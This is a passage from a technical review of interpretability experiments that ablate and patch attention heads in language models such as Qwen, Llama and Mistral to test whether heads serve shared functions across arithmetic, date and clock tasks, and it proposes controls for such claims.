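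Zeroing a head that attends mainly to the first token can also hurt performance on every task family. Researchers commonly interpret this attention pattern as a sign that the head is doing nothing, as Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) note in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. But in many models the first token is the same marker in every prompt, so zeroing the head removes a nearly constant vector. Heads that handle a shared answer format and the universal heads in the Llama models pose the same problem.

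Quirke first screened for heads whose removal does general damage, then asked what the other heads contribute. The study covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and five families of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, number properties such as odd or even, the order of dates, and clock times. Questions about facts, such as capitals, serve as a control. Quirke zeroed the heads one at a time and measured how much the correct answer's log-probability fell in each family. A head's selectivity is the damage to one family minus the largest damage to any other.

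For each of the 18 combinations of model and family, Quirke removed the five highest-ranked heads together. In 13 combinations, the damage fell clearly on the intended family. In two, it also spread to other families, and three failed the selectivity test.

Mistral's arithmetic result shows why the subtraction matters. Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of correct sums by 0.951 nats, but it also lowered the log-probability of correct answers in another task family by 0.953. One head in layer 0 accounts for most of this. Removing it alone lowered the log-probability by 0.877 nats on arithmetic and by almost exactly as much elsewhere.

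In all three models, no head is selected for two families. Quirke concludes that the data don't support a simple account in which the same heads serve all the computations. But the screen makes overlap unlikely, because a head that serves two families equally well has a selectivity near zero and would rarely be selected for either.

### Moving a head's activation into another prompt

Quirke mainly asked whether a head that passes the screen carries the requested computation. Quirke first checked whether a simple classifier could read the task from the selected heads' activations. The classifier identified the task family with 76 to 93 percent accuracy, but it did as well or better on random heads from the same layers, so being able to read the task from the selected heads is weak evidence about those heads in particular.

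The clock-time questions in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, which cut its probability to about 15 percent of its former value. The largest loss in any other family was 0.486 nats. The leading head, head 0 of layer 0, mattered while the model was processing the question. With that head zeroed at every token, restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens recovered 82 percent of the loss, while restoring it at the answer's tokens recovered 6 percent. When all five heads were zeroed, restoring their activations at the prompt's tokens recovered 72 percent.

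If the head signals addition to the rest of the model, its activation from "What time is it 3 hours after 10:00?" should push the model towards adding when placed in the run for "What time is it 3 hours before 10:00?". When Quirke tried this, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats. But it rose by 1.338 nats when the source prompt asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt and differed only on the surface. Even impossible answers became more likely. The activation therefore seems to carry broad information about the source prompt, and the result shows no effect specific to adding.

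Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the control's effect may not be the larger one. The claim is still unsupported, because showing transfer requires a clearly smaller control effect.

Heads in the other two models also repaired nearly all the damage in their own prompts and then failed to transfer anything.

| Model and family | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
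|---|---|---|
| Llama, odd or even and similar | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, order of dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 95% | +0.126 |

In the last row, a control that required the same comparison affected the model at least as much. In total, eight heads or sets of heads repaired most of the damage at the prompt's tokens, but none passed the transfer test.

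The evidence is weaker than the list of failures makes it look. Each family has 25 items in fixed templates, and the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. A negative result also needs proof that the method can detect a positive one. When Quirke injected a function vector into a Qwen prompt that left the task open, the success rate rose from 26.7 to 80 percent, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

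Quirke also trained three tiny transformers on addition and subtraction. Only one developed a compact internal state that determined the operation. Injecting that state raised how often the model switched operations from 4 to 94 percent, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random control. Neither case matches the main experiment, where one head's activation in a large model must override an explicit instruction, so Quirke does not conclude that these models lack a portable signal for the operation.

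### States that do transfer

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) did override an explicit request, but by moving far more than one head's output. They wrote 15 tasks in six domains, including question answering, translation and computer code. Each prompt contains a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as one for the name of the city in the story. They copied the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of one prompt into the model's run on another prompt. If the first prompt asked for a city and the second told a story about Bob in Paris but asked for something else, the model answered "Paris".

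Swapping the residual stream between prompts kept more than 70 percent of the right answer's normal probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across 18 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The result suggests that many models divide retrieval in the same way, with middle layers processing the request and later layers retrieving the answer. It does not identify specific heads, because the residual stream contains the output of all earlier components. Each swap stayed within one task, so it's unknown whether a request from a story task would work in a translation task.

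Patching the whole residual stream could provide the positive control that Quirke lacked. If this patch makes a model add when the prompt asks it to subtract, but patching one head's output doesn't, then the test works and that head alone does not determine the operation.

Function vectors need only a few heads and transfer between prompts for the same task, although their performance varies widely between models. Ye and colleagues found a similar mechanism in a two-step problem. They gave Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. After 16 such examples, the model gave an answer one too high on 86 percent of prompts. Replacing the outputs of six late-layer heads with their outputs on ordinary sums restored ordinary addition on every prompt, while doing the same to six random heads changed little.

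The heads' outputs also worked in a different context. After "2=2", a model should complete "3=" with 3. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to the residual stream, the model shifted towards 4. No single head did all of this. One raised the logit of the next number, one lowered the logit of the number itself, and another raised every larger digit. All nine heads contribute to the same answer, so even a close match between their effects would not mean they do the same thing.

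Removing the six heads also substantially lowered accuracy when the answers were two too high, when the right option in exam questions was one letter further on, in a simple letter cipher, and in base-8 addition. Some accuracy remained on the exam questions and the cipher, so the model must also use other components there. Among the studies discussed here, this is one of the better cases of heads keeping a function across different subject matter, but every task is artificial and involves shifting an answer by a small amount. One head mainly wrote shifts of two, and it had a stronger effect when the task required a shift of two than when it required a shift of one. A stable function can produce this kind of variation in effect size.

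Base-8 addition shows the risk of naming a component's function after the task it affects. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43, two more than the ordinary answer. On sums that needed such a correction, the model made the right one at most 16 percent of the time, and it sometimes changed sums that were already right. Removing the heads stopped both kinds of change. The heads are necessary for the model's limited success in base 8, but they seem to supply only a crude tendency to add a fixed amount.

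Opiełka and colleagues, who found that function vectors for one relation changed with the question format, also give a more general reason to doubt that the same effect means the same function. According to Quirke's summary, the heads with causal effects are largely different from the heads that represent a relation in an invariant way. Ranking heads by the damage their removal does would therefore tend to miss those whose content stays the same. A head that matters in both open completions and multiple-choice questions may pass on different information in each.

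### Tests for a claim of shared function

To deal with compensation, an experimenter should report the head's direct contribution alongside its removal effect in every family. If the direct contributions are similar across families but the removal effects differ, the experimenter should remove the head and remeasure every other head's effect, as Gong and colleagues do, separately for each family. Direct contributions are useful mainly for later heads. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large effects even though those layers contributed almost nothing directly.

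The experimenter can test whether a head matters only through the scale of the residual stream by repeating the removal with the normalisation factor held at its value in the intact run. Rushing and Nanda suggest this, and also advise against zero ablation because it disturbs the scale most. If the effect disappears in every task family with the factor held fixed, the experimenter should not attribute any task-specific function to the head.

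The restoration test takes little extra work. If restoring a head's activation undoes the damage at the prompt's tokens in three families but at the answer's tokens in the fourth, the head probably has a different function in the fourth, even if its effects are similar in all four. The same pattern in all four would be consistent with one function, but Quirke's clock-time head shows that this is weak evidence.

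Transfer between families is the hardest test, and it requires a specific claim about what information the head carries. Suppose head A signals whether the answer is later or earlier than a starting point. The experimenter records A's activation at the last token of "What time is it 3 hours after 10:00?" and puts it into the run for "What day is it 3 days before Friday?", where the right answer is Tuesday. If A carries a general signal for "later", the model should now prefer Monday, which is 3 days after Friday.

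Four controls make the result interpretable:

- A source prompt that also asks for an earlier time should leave the answer at Tuesday.
- A source prompt with the same answer as the first one but a different operation should not produce Monday.
- A random vector of the same size should not produce it either.
- Moving the whole residual stream at that position should produce Monday, because otherwise the test may be unable to detect a signal that is there.

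The experimenter should count the prompts on which the preferred answer switches, since log-probabilities can move for many reasons.

Swapping A's activation between two prompts might switch the answers when both prompts are about clock times or both are about dates, but not when one is about a clock time and the other a date. That result would support the claim that A carries the operation in both families, but not that both families use the same signal.
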